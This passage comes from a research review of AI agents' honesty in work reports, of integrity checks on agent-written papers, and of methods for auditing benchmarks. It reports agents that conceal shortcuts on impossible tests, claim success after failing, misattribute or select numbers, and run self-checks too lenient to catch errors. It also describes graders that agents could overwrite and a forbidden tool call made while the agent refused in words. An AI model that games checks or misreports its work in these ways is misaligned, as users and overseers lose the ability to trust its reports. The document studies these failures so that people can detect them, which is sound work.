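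Ghosh then tested three larger Claude models on tasks with impossible tests. In 55 runs, a model passed by writing code for the one input that the faulty test checked. The model admitted this in all 55 when Ghosh asked for a final report. Without being asked, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. They mostly wrote no visible text, and the task ended as soon as the tests passed, so this was closer to an omission than a false report, though a user who never asked would not have known.

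### What the companies measure

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes two tests of honest reporting. The first uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false statements from a model about what it did, which tools it had or what it checked. At the highest reasoning level, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. In a slightly revised version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol made them nearly eight times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the rates behind these ratios do not reflect ordinary use.

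The second test asks the model a question that normally requires a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in 77.8% of its final answers and Astra in 1.6%, a ratio of nearly 50. An earlier part of the card puts the ratio at 10, which is still a large improvement. The ratios probably differ because OpenAI revised the test between the two results, which shows how sensitive such ratios are to changes in the test.

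*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) had already described agents that hit an obstacle in their environment and then hid the failure or claimed to have done things they hadn't.

OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception, so customers may see fewer false statements. But a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning level. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehavior were weak evidence.

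In a third test, closer to everyday work, OpenAI had each model redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with a simulator standing in for the tools. A monitoring model flagged low-severity misbehavior in 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as one example of such misbehavior, but the percentages also include other kinds, such as ignoring instructions, so the rate of false reports that the monitor detected must be lower.

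Anthropic reports in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false. This finding is about honesty in general and doesn't include a rate of misreported work, but an operator's instructions could presumably affect work reports too.

### Why the rates differ

The main results look inconsistent until one compares what each researcher counted.

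| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 random reports | 37% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate report by the agent | 16,118 episodes that developers complained about | 23% |
| Advani, τ²-bench | Claim of success | 1,288 failed airline and retail runs | 47% |
| Advani, AppWorld | "Success" recorded | 1,879 failed runs with a status | 76% |
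| Parikh | Shortcut reported as finished work | 12 runs per agent | 0% for most |
| Ghosh, pilot | Hidden failure | 36 runs on impossible tasks | 0% |
| OpenAI, search test | Broken tool not mentioned | Final answers | 1.6% (Astra), 78% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The measured rate of misreporting depends most on how each study defines it. Yang and colleagues count a guessed cause or a slightly exaggerated feature as misreporting, even in an otherwise accurate report. Parikh's shortcut test and Ghosh's pilot count only reports that conceal a known problem. Together, the results suggest that agents overstate their work much more often than they knowingly hide a failure, although the tests for hidden failures are small.

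The rate also depends on which runs are counted. Advani's percentages leave out every successful run, so they would stay high even for an agent that almost never failed. But successful runs can also contain unfaithful claims, which Advani's method misses.

Longer jobs probably produce more false reports, since each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. The controlled tests used small repositories where the agent had one main thing to disclose. But none of these researchers varied only the length of a job, and in Advani's results on AppWorld, agents claimed success in a smaller share of their failures on the hardest tasks (70%) than on the easiest (88%).

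Finally, the models have changed. The SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues describe date from January to April 2026, and nearly all responses with a recorded model came from Claude. If Yang and colleagues' sample is similar, their 37% mainly describes Claude models from early 2026. The large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra suggests newer models could do much better. OpenAI's simulation comes closest to checking Astra on everyday work, but its monitor looked for misbehavior, not for every claim that the records don't support.

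## Where do wrong numbers in agent-written papers come from?

Agents now run experiments and write complete research papers about them. Numbers matter more in these papers than in the coding reports that Yang and colleagues studied. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) extracted 14,577 decimals, percentages and similar values from 99 agent-written papers, an average of 147 per paper.

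An unsupported number in an agent-written paper may be fabricated, or it may be a real value that the agent misattributed, taking it from another experiment, metric or run in its files. Someone with the files can often correct a misattributed number, but a fabricated one may mean that the experiment never took place. GRIM and statcheck only compare numbers within a paper, so a reviewer needs the files behind the paper to distinguish the two errors.

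### 135 papers and their files

The 99 papers come from a benchmark that publishes those files. To build it, Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nobody had published an answer to any of them, so the benchmark has no reference solutions. Instead, each scientist listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet.

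Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. They received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, then worked with internet access and no time limit. Each agent had to hand in a paper, its code and the logs of its experiments.

GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 papers, working as an agent that could open the files. It answered questions about each paper's integrity, such as whether the reported numbers could be traced to the logs, and about its completeness and scientific success. It graded every paper four times, and a paper passed a question only if it passed in at least three gradings. A paper that failed one question failed that whole part of the assessment.

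No paper passed all three parts. Only 21 passed the integrity check, and they came from three agents:

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Average share of integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
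| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

The all-or-nothing rule is strict, because a single error fails a paper. If the pass mark were 90% of the questions, Astra would pass on 13 papers, and Sol and Opus 5.5 on nine each. The other six agents would still pass on none.

The judge found a mismatch between the paper and the code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work the agent hadn't done in 68. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Only two papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into its code.

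Some agents were misled by their own checks. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch program included only one setting. It then wrote a second program to confirm that every run had finished. This program took its list of expected runs from the launch program instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs by hand and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58.

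Longer runs don't seem to cause the wrong numbers. The papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours and those that failed took 9.2, but the weaker agents also tended to be slower. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the problem, the link between running time and integrity disappeared.

### Fabricated or misattributed?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues first reviewed the judge's answers to 2,376 integrity questions. Papers failed 52% of the questions about whether the text matched the code and 38% of those about whether numbers could be traced. They failed only about 1% of those about hard-coded results or other people's code. In typical failures, an agent reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions of an experiment when it had run nine.

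Lee and colleagues conclude that overt cheating was rare. That is mostly fair, but their counts also include 23 papers whose agents used held-out data, which is reserved for the final test, while still developing their methods. This can inflate a result considerably, even if the agent didn't intend it.

The judge's questions cover a whole paper or a few of its main results. To find out where individual numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the agent's files, and could also search the other files. A number counted as traceable if an entry gave that value for the quantity in the sentence, and as having the wrong source if the value occurred only for something else.

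Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable, 47 had the wrong source and 6 had no source. This means 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) existed somewhere in the agent's files. The researchers estimate this share at 81% after correcting for the sample, which deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved.

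The labels seem fairly reliable. A second annotator independently labeled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 94% of them. But both annotators belonged to the research team, and agreement was lower before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the team's written rules.

Agents misattributed numbers in several ways. One agent reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992 for its new method, but the value came from the older method that the new one was supposed to beat. Another reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as an error rate. Others reported the result of a single run as the average of three.

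Some of the six numbers with no source were quoted from earlier research, and others were probably calculations the agent made while writing and never saved. Alfaqeeh and colleagues couldn't establish from the files alone that any of the six was invented.

However, the four-in-five figure is weaker evidence against fabrication than it appears, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented value will often match one by accident. The researchers showed this by deliberately shifting reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place. About 88% of the altered values still occurred somewhere in the agent's files. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would have appeared in the files by coincidence, which is the number the annotators found there.

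Some of the matches look accidental. One agent reported that its method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, and the only match was a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues write that only a few matches came from unrelated lines like this. Other matches are much easier to explain as copying mistakes, such as a standard deviation in place of an average, or the old method's score in place of the new one's. Misattribution is therefore clearly common, but its true share of the unsupported numbers could be well below four in five.

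### Why searching for the number fails

In the labeled samples, the obvious check, searching the agent's files for each number, accepted every traceable number but also 87–95% of the numbers with the wrong source or none. The search mainly rejects values that appear nowhere in the files, and few of the unsupported numbers were missing from them.

Agents save results for every method, dataset, setting and repetition, along with timings and configuration values, so a number with two or three decimal places can easily occur dozens of times among them. A useful check therefore has to establish which run and which measurement produced the number.

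### How the checker traces a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this without a language model, so it gives the same verdict every time. It works in five steps.

1. It extracts the numbers. The program collects every number in the paper with a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent, provided it has at least two significant digits. It saves the words around each one or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It leaves out whole numbers, so it wouldn't notice an agent that claimed ten runs after doing nine.

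2. It looks for matching values. The program searches only the result files and logs, because a number in the agent's own prose or code doesn't prove that an experiment produced it. Suppose the paper gives the value *v* to *d* decimal places and a file contains the value *u*. The two match if

   |*u* − *v*| ≤ 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ

   This is the same allowance for rounding as in the GRIM test. For percentages, the program also tries 100*u*, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.

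3. It compares the contexts. Let *C* be the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and *E* the set of words that label the matching entry, such as its column heading and filename. The score is

   *s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The numerator counts the words the two sets share. The denominator lowers the score of entries with long, general labels that would overlap with almost anything. For example, if *C* has nine words, *E* has ten and they share three, the two sets contain 16 different words and the score is 3/(4 × 3), or 0.25. With only one shared word, the score would be about 0.08. The program keeps the highest score among the matching entries, ignoring bulk data such as long lists of raw measurements.

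4. It repeats the search with ten decoys. These are false values close to the real one, *v* + *k* × 10⁻ᵈ, where *k* is ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 or ±10. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If *b* decoys score at least as high as the reported number, then

   *p* = (1 + *b*)/11

   A low *p* means that nearby false values don't fit the sentence as well as the reported one does.

5. It gives a verdict. The program certifies the number if its score is at least 0.12 and *p* is at most 0.1. Since 1/11 is about 0.09 and 2/11 is about 0.18, the number has to beat all ten decoys. Otherwise, the program leaves it open and records whether it found any matching value.

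In one case from the sample, an agent reported that a measure called half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The program found two matching values, and the better match was the entry "half_chain_entropy_bits", with the value 0.87487. That match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the program certified the number.

The other agent reported a result of 0.1000 for a method that worked from raw sensor data. That value occurred 24 times in its files, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a configuration setting, with a match score of only 0.11, and the program left the number unresolved. The annotators independently labeled the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

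### What a certificate means

The program certified 85 of the 211 labeled results, and the annotators had found 78 of those 85 traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The researchers had set the thresholds before labeling anything. On papers they had held back for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The context score is the main check against misattributed numbers. It raised precision from 77% to 92% by itself, and adding the decoy test did not raise it further. But the decoy test was much better at stopping deliberately wrong values, cutting the share that the program would have certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. It is therefore the main defense against fabricated numbers, which may be more common than the annotators' labels suggest.

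Because the program is this cautious, it certified only about 23% of all results. Most of the uncertified results checked were still traceable, 19 of 31 in the final test and 61 of 95 in the earlier sample, so a reviewer who treated every uncertified number as wrong would be mistaken about most of them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 numbers that the program had left unresolved even though they were traceable. In 13 cases, the program found the right entry but gave it a slightly too low score, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and many of its words were unrelated to the one being checked. In six, the files held so many similar results that a wrong entry fit equally well. In the other 18, a wrong entry scored highest.

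A certificate shows only that the number came from the right place, not that the experiment was sound. An agent could accurately report the output of a badly designed test, and the program would certify it.

Across all 99 papers, the program certified 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers, 63% in Sol's, and 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret this as a real difference in how traceable the agents' numbers are. They argue that the program recognizes traceable numbers equally well for every agent, because in the labeled sample it certified 50% of Sol's traceable numbers and 49% of the other agents'.

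The arithmetic contradicts this. If the program certified 63% of Sol's numbers and was right 92% of the time, at least 58% of Sol's numbers must be both traceable and certified. The program must then have certified at least 58% of Sol's traceable numbers, compared with about a third for the agents overall. The sample probably hid this difference because the researchers tried to draw about 40% of each paper's labeled numbers from the certified ones, however many there were.

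So part of the gap comes from how clearly the agents label their files. Astra and Sol may well be more accurate, as the judge's results suggest, but the certified shares exaggerate their lead. Astra's 76% is also based on only four papers, with a total of 113 numbers, because the program couldn't process the largest sets of files.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 93% of the judge's integrity questions in the papers that the program could process, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers, which is an unusual combination. Between two and three of the judge's questions per paper were about tracing numbers, so the judge may have checked headline results that were right and missed problems elsewhere. The researchers read 14 of Opus 5.5's uncertified numbers. Some were traceable but in crowded sentences, and others appeared in no file. The sample is too small to tell which was more common.

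### Asking a language model to check

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions and the same three candidate entries for each number. This table covers 129 results that the researchers hadn't used to adjust any of the methods, and 94 of these were traceable.

| Method | Results accepted | Accepted and traceable | Share of accepted results that were traceable |
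|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 74% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% |
| Checker and Claude together | 52 | 51 | 98% |

Claude found nearly all the traceable numbers, with the same precision as the checker, but it was worse at catching misattribution. Across all 211 labeled results, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 were real values from the wrong source, and Claude seems to have accepted them because the number and the label beside it were both plausible.

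The researchers recommend running the checker first, then having a language model sort the remaining numbers for human review. That seems sensible, since the two rarely made the same mistake. But Claude relied on the checker to find the candidate entries, so the test doesn't show how well Claude would do alone.

### A second judge passes twice as many papers

The integrity results also depend on the judge. Astra graded its own papers along with its competitors' and ranked itself first. To check Astra's grading, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers with the benchmark's own instructions and questions. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while Astra had passed six. The two disagreed on eight papers, seven of which Claude passed and Astra failed.

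| Developer of the agent | Papers | Questions failed, Astra as judge | Questions failed, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Makers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first and the open-weight agents last, so Astra's high ranking of OpenAI's agents isn't just favoritism. The failure rate Claude reported was furthest below Astra's for Anthropic's agents, which could mean that Claude favors its own developer. But the gap between the judges didn't differ by a statistically significant amount across the groups of agents, and OpenAI's agents had few failures that a lenient judge could have overlooked. The two judges also ran on different scaffolds and had different access to the files.

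Some of the disagreement may be noise, because Claude graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. In a separate test on 52 papers, Lee and colleagues found that a Claude Opus 5.5 judge reached the same integrity verdict in all four gradings for 69% of papers, compared with 87% for Astra.

Nobody has shown which judge is closer to a careful human reviewer. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists behind the original papers to assess some of the follow-ups. The official grading matched all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had met its goal, but that doesn't test whether the judge can identify which run produced a number. The 21 passes are therefore best read as one judge's results under a strict rule, and another judge could plausibly have passed many more.

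### Real numbers from the luckiest run

A number can come from the experiment the agent names and still mislead readers if the agent ran that experiment many times and reported only the best result. In 2026, Owen found agents doing this in InnovationEval, an Epoch AI study of whether AI can automate AI research. According to a summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. When Owen removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

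Part of such an improvement is luck, as with OpenAI's choice of the best score at any reasoning level. Suppose a method's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will typically score about 81.5%. Comparing that with a single run of an older, equally good method would suggest a gain of about 1.5 points. An agent that picks the best run separately for each dataset inflates the score on each one, so the result looks like a consistent improvement.

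A number chosen this way would pass the checker, because the value is in the right file under the right name. To detect the selection, a reviewer has to know how many runs the agent discarded. Into the Unknown found that papers failed only 5% of the questions about selective reporting. Either the practice was uncommon there, or the judge missed it.

The agents' transcripts in InnovationEval showed that they knew they were reporting results selectively. This awareness makes selective reporting harder to excuse than copying a value from the wrong row, although it doesn't prove that the agents meant to deceive. Human researchers have long reported results selectively too, and readers can allow for it if the paper gives the number of runs.

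Most developers of research agents don't publish enough for outsiders to check their results. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, an outsider can run a new experiment but can't tell which of the old ones produced a number in the paper.

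In 2025, Beel and colleagues tested the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. They found invented numerical results, as well as conclusions that its experiments didn't support. The same year, MLR-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, reported fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

Into the Unknown found that 84% of papers failed its integrity check, close to the 80% in MLR-Bench. The similar rates don't show that agents made no progress, because Into the Unknown used different problems and a stricter rule, and its best agent passed on 11 of 15 papers. MLR-Bench also counted fabricated and invalid results together, so its rate doesn't measure how many of the numbers agents made up.

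### One sign error, three withdrawn manuscripts

Tracing a result to its source doesn't help if the source is wrong. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts with results on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. It withdrew three of them the next day and gave its reasons in the history file of the manuscripts' public repository. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the cause was a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

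A much simpler invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a proof needs two equal terms to cancel, so that *a* − *a* = 0, and then uses that zero to construct a mathematical object. If the second term should have had a plus sign, the sum is 2*a*, and the object may not exist. Two later papers build on that object. Every new step in them may be valid, but their conclusions are unproven because they assume the object exists.

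A reviewer who read only one of the later papers could check all its new steps and find nothing wrong. The three papers also wouldn't be independent evidence for the construction, since they all depend on the same line. The same problem can occur in an experimental paper when an agent miscalculates a baseline once and then compares every new method with it.

Computer-checked proofs prevent this kind of error. Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, including the earlier results the proof uses, would reject an argument that depends on a wrong sign. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The repository's introduction warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

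OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, says the changes repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed an outdated citation. Leech and colleagues note that such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. The revisions and the three withdrawals together affected 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, counting only problems found within days.

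OpenAI handled the withdrawals more openly than the changes to Astra's launch page a month earlier. It gave a public reason and attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn manuscript. Before anyone reported the error, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* had set out procedures for revising and citing the papers. But a copy downloaded on October 6 has no warning, and a mathematician who builds on one of the two dependent papers would have to look up its history to learn that the result it relies on was flawed.

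## How do reviewers check a result before accepting it?

OpenAI published its withdrawn manuscripts in full, so any mathematician could check them line by line. Someone reviewing an agent's score usually has much less to work with, sometimes only the announcement. Many benchmarks publish their tasks and grading code, a few leaderboards release trajectories and logs, and anyone with enough money can rerun the test if access to the model is sold.

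Checks that need more access tend to take more effort and catch faults that easier checks miss. The easier checks are still needed, because a reviewer who reruns a benchmark with the same wrong answer key will get the same wrong score.

### Reading the announcement's conditions

After checking the arithmetic, a reviewer can read the footnotes. They may give the exact model, its reasoning level, the scaffold, the number of runs and tasks, what the agent could access on the web, and who ran the test. If two scores in the same row of a table differ in any of these, the gap between them may not reflect a difference between the models. This check is enough to catch the mismatched ARC-AGI-3 scores in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, because ARC Prize published the results for both scaffolds the same day.

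Footnotes rarely explain what the software did with runs that crashed or returned nothing usable. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) checked the code of 50 popular repositories for testing and training agents. (This Liu is not the one who audited HAL.) None of the 50 reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the score. In 31 cases the software dropped failed runs without a visible count, in 11 it included them in the score, and in nine it logged them elsewhere. The cases total 51 because one repository handles two kinds of test differently.

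The audit covered only software, not papers. A careful researcher can still count failed runs by hand, but readers shouldn't assume that anyone did.

Masters and colleagues also took published outputs and changed only the rule that turns them into a score:

| Benchmark | Two rules for the same outputs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and GPQA | Different ways of running the test or extracting the answer | 0.6 and 1.0 points |
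| BrowseComp | Fixed matching rule, or a language model as judge | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Count missing fixes as failures, or leave them out | Gap between two agents shrinks from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
| TAU-bench | Compare the final database, or compare the agent's actions | 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places |
| MLE-Bench | Count results above the median, or only gold medals | 34.2% falls to 13.3% |

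The MLE-Bench effect is the largest but the least worrying, because beating the median and winning gold in a machine-learning competition are clearly different achievements. The score misleads only if nobody says which one it counts. The TAU-bench result is more serious because either rule could seem to measure whether the agent served the customer properly.

In the SWE-bench case, one agent submitted no fix for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the other for four. Leaving those tasks out helps the agent that gave up more often.

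### Testing the benchmark itself

With the tasks and grading code, a reviewer can test a benchmark before any agent attempts it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, collected such tests into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers three subjects:

- the tasks, which an agent should be able to do if, and only if, it has the ability in question;
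- the grader, which should pass a run if, and only if, the agent did the task;
- the reporting, including known weaknesses and statistical uncertainty.

They applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had faulty tasks, seven had faulty grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

One of the simplest tests is to run the benchmark on an agent that does nothing. On TAU-bench Airline, such an agent passes 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. It passes because some customers ask for things the airline forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. The grader therefore passes an agent that never answers as well as one that correctly explains the refusal.

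Other graders are open to tampering. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's system. The agent could list and overwrite the archive's files without the password, so it could have replaced every test with one that always passes and scored 100%. OSWorld could instead score agents too low, because websites had changed since its release. The changes broke 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points.

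Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. For one type of attack, the grader looked for the command "SLEEP" in the database's log without checking that the database had run it. This error had raised scores by 32.5 points.

A second simple check is to submit a benchmark's reference solutions for grading. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, did this for all 113 tasks of the coding benchmark DeepSWE. The check took less than an hour, cost less than a dollar and required no model. Four reference solutions failed their tasks' tests. Kim doesn't conclude that the four tasks are broken, because an unreliable test or a change in the surrounding software could also explain the failures.

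These two tests catch graders that accept an empty submission or reject a known correct answer. They would miss a grader that accepts a half-finished fix, the most common fault in one outside audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Liu adds that a benchmark can pass the whole checklist while a leaderboard that uses it has all the faults found on HAL and τ²-bench. The checklist covers the grading rule, but those faults came from the software that applied the rule and stored the results.

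### Reading trajectories

Trajectories show how an agent reached a result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists what reviewers have found in them. Some scores were too high because agents looked up answers or edited the evaluation code. Others were too low because a tool was missing or the grader counted refusals as failures. Trajectories can also show costly mistakes that don't show up in a pass rate, such as refunding or charging a customer more than double the correct amount.

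Kapoor and colleagues checked their own HAL results by using a tool called Docent to have a language model read the transcripts and flag any that met written criteria. In the runs on TAU-bench Airline, this led them to a file of worked examples that one scaffold showed to the model before each task. Some of the examples were tasks from the test itself. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official repository, and the team had already spent about $1,000 testing models with it, but they discarded all its results.

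The scores alone would have raised little suspicion. On the 41 tasks that Liu re-graded, the scaffold with the leaked examples scored higher than Tool-Calling with five of the nine models that ran on both, and lower with the other four.

HAL's review also identified eight runs on AssistantBench, a test of web research, in which an agent had found the official answer online. Reviewers can also find harness faults by reading trajectories. If a provider rejects requests because too many arrive at once and the scaffold doesn't try again, the harness stores a wrong answer that the model never gave.

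#### How to do it well

Asking a model whether an agent cheated is too vague to give reliable results. Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Decide what the review is for, such as testing whether the score is too high.
2. Make sure the logs contain everything needed to judge the behaviour, including the agent's full instructions.
3. Write precise criteria, then compare the model's labels with human judgement on runs that played no part in writing them.
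4. Compare successful runs with failed ones. If nearly all the cheating occurred in runs that failed anyway, it can't have raised the score much.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts with the purpose. In its worked example, the purpose is to find out whether a test of 40 hacking challenges worked as intended.

The purpose of a check determines which mistakes matter. When a fault is rare and serious, a reviewer can accept many false alarms to avoid missing a case. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a scan for leaked answers that its developers deliberately made oversensitive. It flagged 348 passages in seven tasks, but people who read them found no real leaks, so reporting 348 leaks would have been wrong. For example, the scan flagged the phrase "ground truth" where agents had used it for test cases they invented themselves.

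HAL's reader was much more precise. People checked samples of its flags on three benchmarks and agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of them. They didn't measure how many cases it missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts it hadn't flagged.

#### Half the airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on TAU-bench Airline with 13 models. Language models read the trajectory of each run without seeing the verdict and judged whether the run should have passed. The researchers then checked the suspect tasks by hand and found faults in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. The reference solution conflicted with the airline's policy in nine tasks, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading was wrong in the other eight.

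Without the 25 faulty tasks, the models' average pass^5 (the chance of succeeding on all five attempts) rose from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the remaining 25. Their average on the faulty tasks was therefore (50 × 20.8 − 25 × 40.0)/25, or 1.6%. A score that low could mean that the tasks were broken or just that they were hard.

The method makes it hard to tell how much of the increase is a correction. The researchers began with tasks that agents almost always failed, and removing such tasks raises the average score whether or not they are faulty. The faults are probably real, because another team independently found many of them. But the doubling is a poor guide to how much other scores on this benchmark should rise.

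Together, this result and the do-nothing test mean that an agent could pass some TAU-bench Airline tasks by doing nothing, but could fail others even when it did them properly.

The trajectories also showed differences between models with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the airline's policy when a customer kept pushing. That difference would matter to an airline, although it is based on only 13 tasks.

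#### Is it worth the trouble?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks don't remove the need to check how an agent got its result, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. This is convincing given how often experienced teams have missed one. Only the outcome matters to a customer once a job is finished, but a benchmark score is a prediction about future jobs, and a success that depended on a leaked answer won't carry over to them.

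The strongest objection to having a model read trajectories is that the model can be wrong too, so its findings also need checking. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and HAL's precision supports this. But the models in Advani's study were poor at detecting agents that falsely claimed success. Kirgis and colleagues' argument therefore seems right for narrow, well-defined questions but doubtful for broad ones, such as whether the agent completed the whole task.

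### Recomputing scores from logs

A reviewer can recalculate published numbers from stored verdicts, actions and costs, as Liu did in an audit of HAL and τ²-bench. Liu warns that rerunning a project's own code would just reproduce its errors, so the reviewer should write the calculation independently, starting from the lowest-level records.

Published logs can go unchecked. According to Liu, an October 2026 survey from the group behind HAL cited the leaderboard's cost reporting as a good example of shared infrastructure, even though Liu had found that costs were doubled in some rows.

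Liu proposes five additions to leaderboards, each requiring only a few lines of code:

- **Graded fraction.** A leaderboard should print it beside the score. A row with "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have warned readers about HAL's Generalist scaffold.
- **Cost from top-level log entries.** The script should ignore entries nested inside others and print the ratio between the two totals. A ratio of exactly 2 is a clear sign of double counting.
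- **A named author for every action.** The record should state whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader acted. This would have exposed the grader's actions in HAL's trajectories.
- **Fixed grader versions.** Each score should name the grading code and task data behind it, with a before-and-after table for every re-grade. The command should also stop if too many replayed tool responses differ from the originals. That would have blocked the telecom scores that fell by up to 82 points.
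- **Corrections stored with the data.** A file inside the download should list each known fault, the affected records and the remedy. HAL has put its notes on its website instead.

τ²-bench already does part of what the fourth proposal asks. It shows results from version 2.0 on a separate tab, with a warning not to compare them with older ones.

These additions would catch the faults Liu found, but not every silent error. In Chen's study, the grader ran but compared the answer key with itself, so the graded fraction would not have revealed the error.

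Masters and colleagues propose a fuller package, the rollout card, which contains the record of each run, the rule behind each score and a list of what that rule leaves out. Reviewers can also use such records to answer questions that the original researchers didn't ask. In one released safety dataset, Masters and colleagues looked at 4,855 responses whose text the test had rated safe. In 1,002 of them (21%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call, almost always while refusing the request in words.

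A developer who publishes a rollout card can still choose a flattering measure or release only some of the runs. Companies may also refuse to publish logs that contain trade secrets, private data or benchmark answers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

### Running the test again

An independent run can show what happens with another scaffold or on another day, which logs of the original run can't. Reviewers can carry one out even if the company has released only the model.

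Epoch AI compared reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer. It divided each difference by the standard error of its own score and treated a result beyond about ±1.96 as significant at the usual 5% level. For GPT-5, this gives (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2, or 0.55. The last column below is 1.96 times Epoch's standard error, the smallest gap that would have counted as significant.

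| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Difference | Smallest gap flagged |
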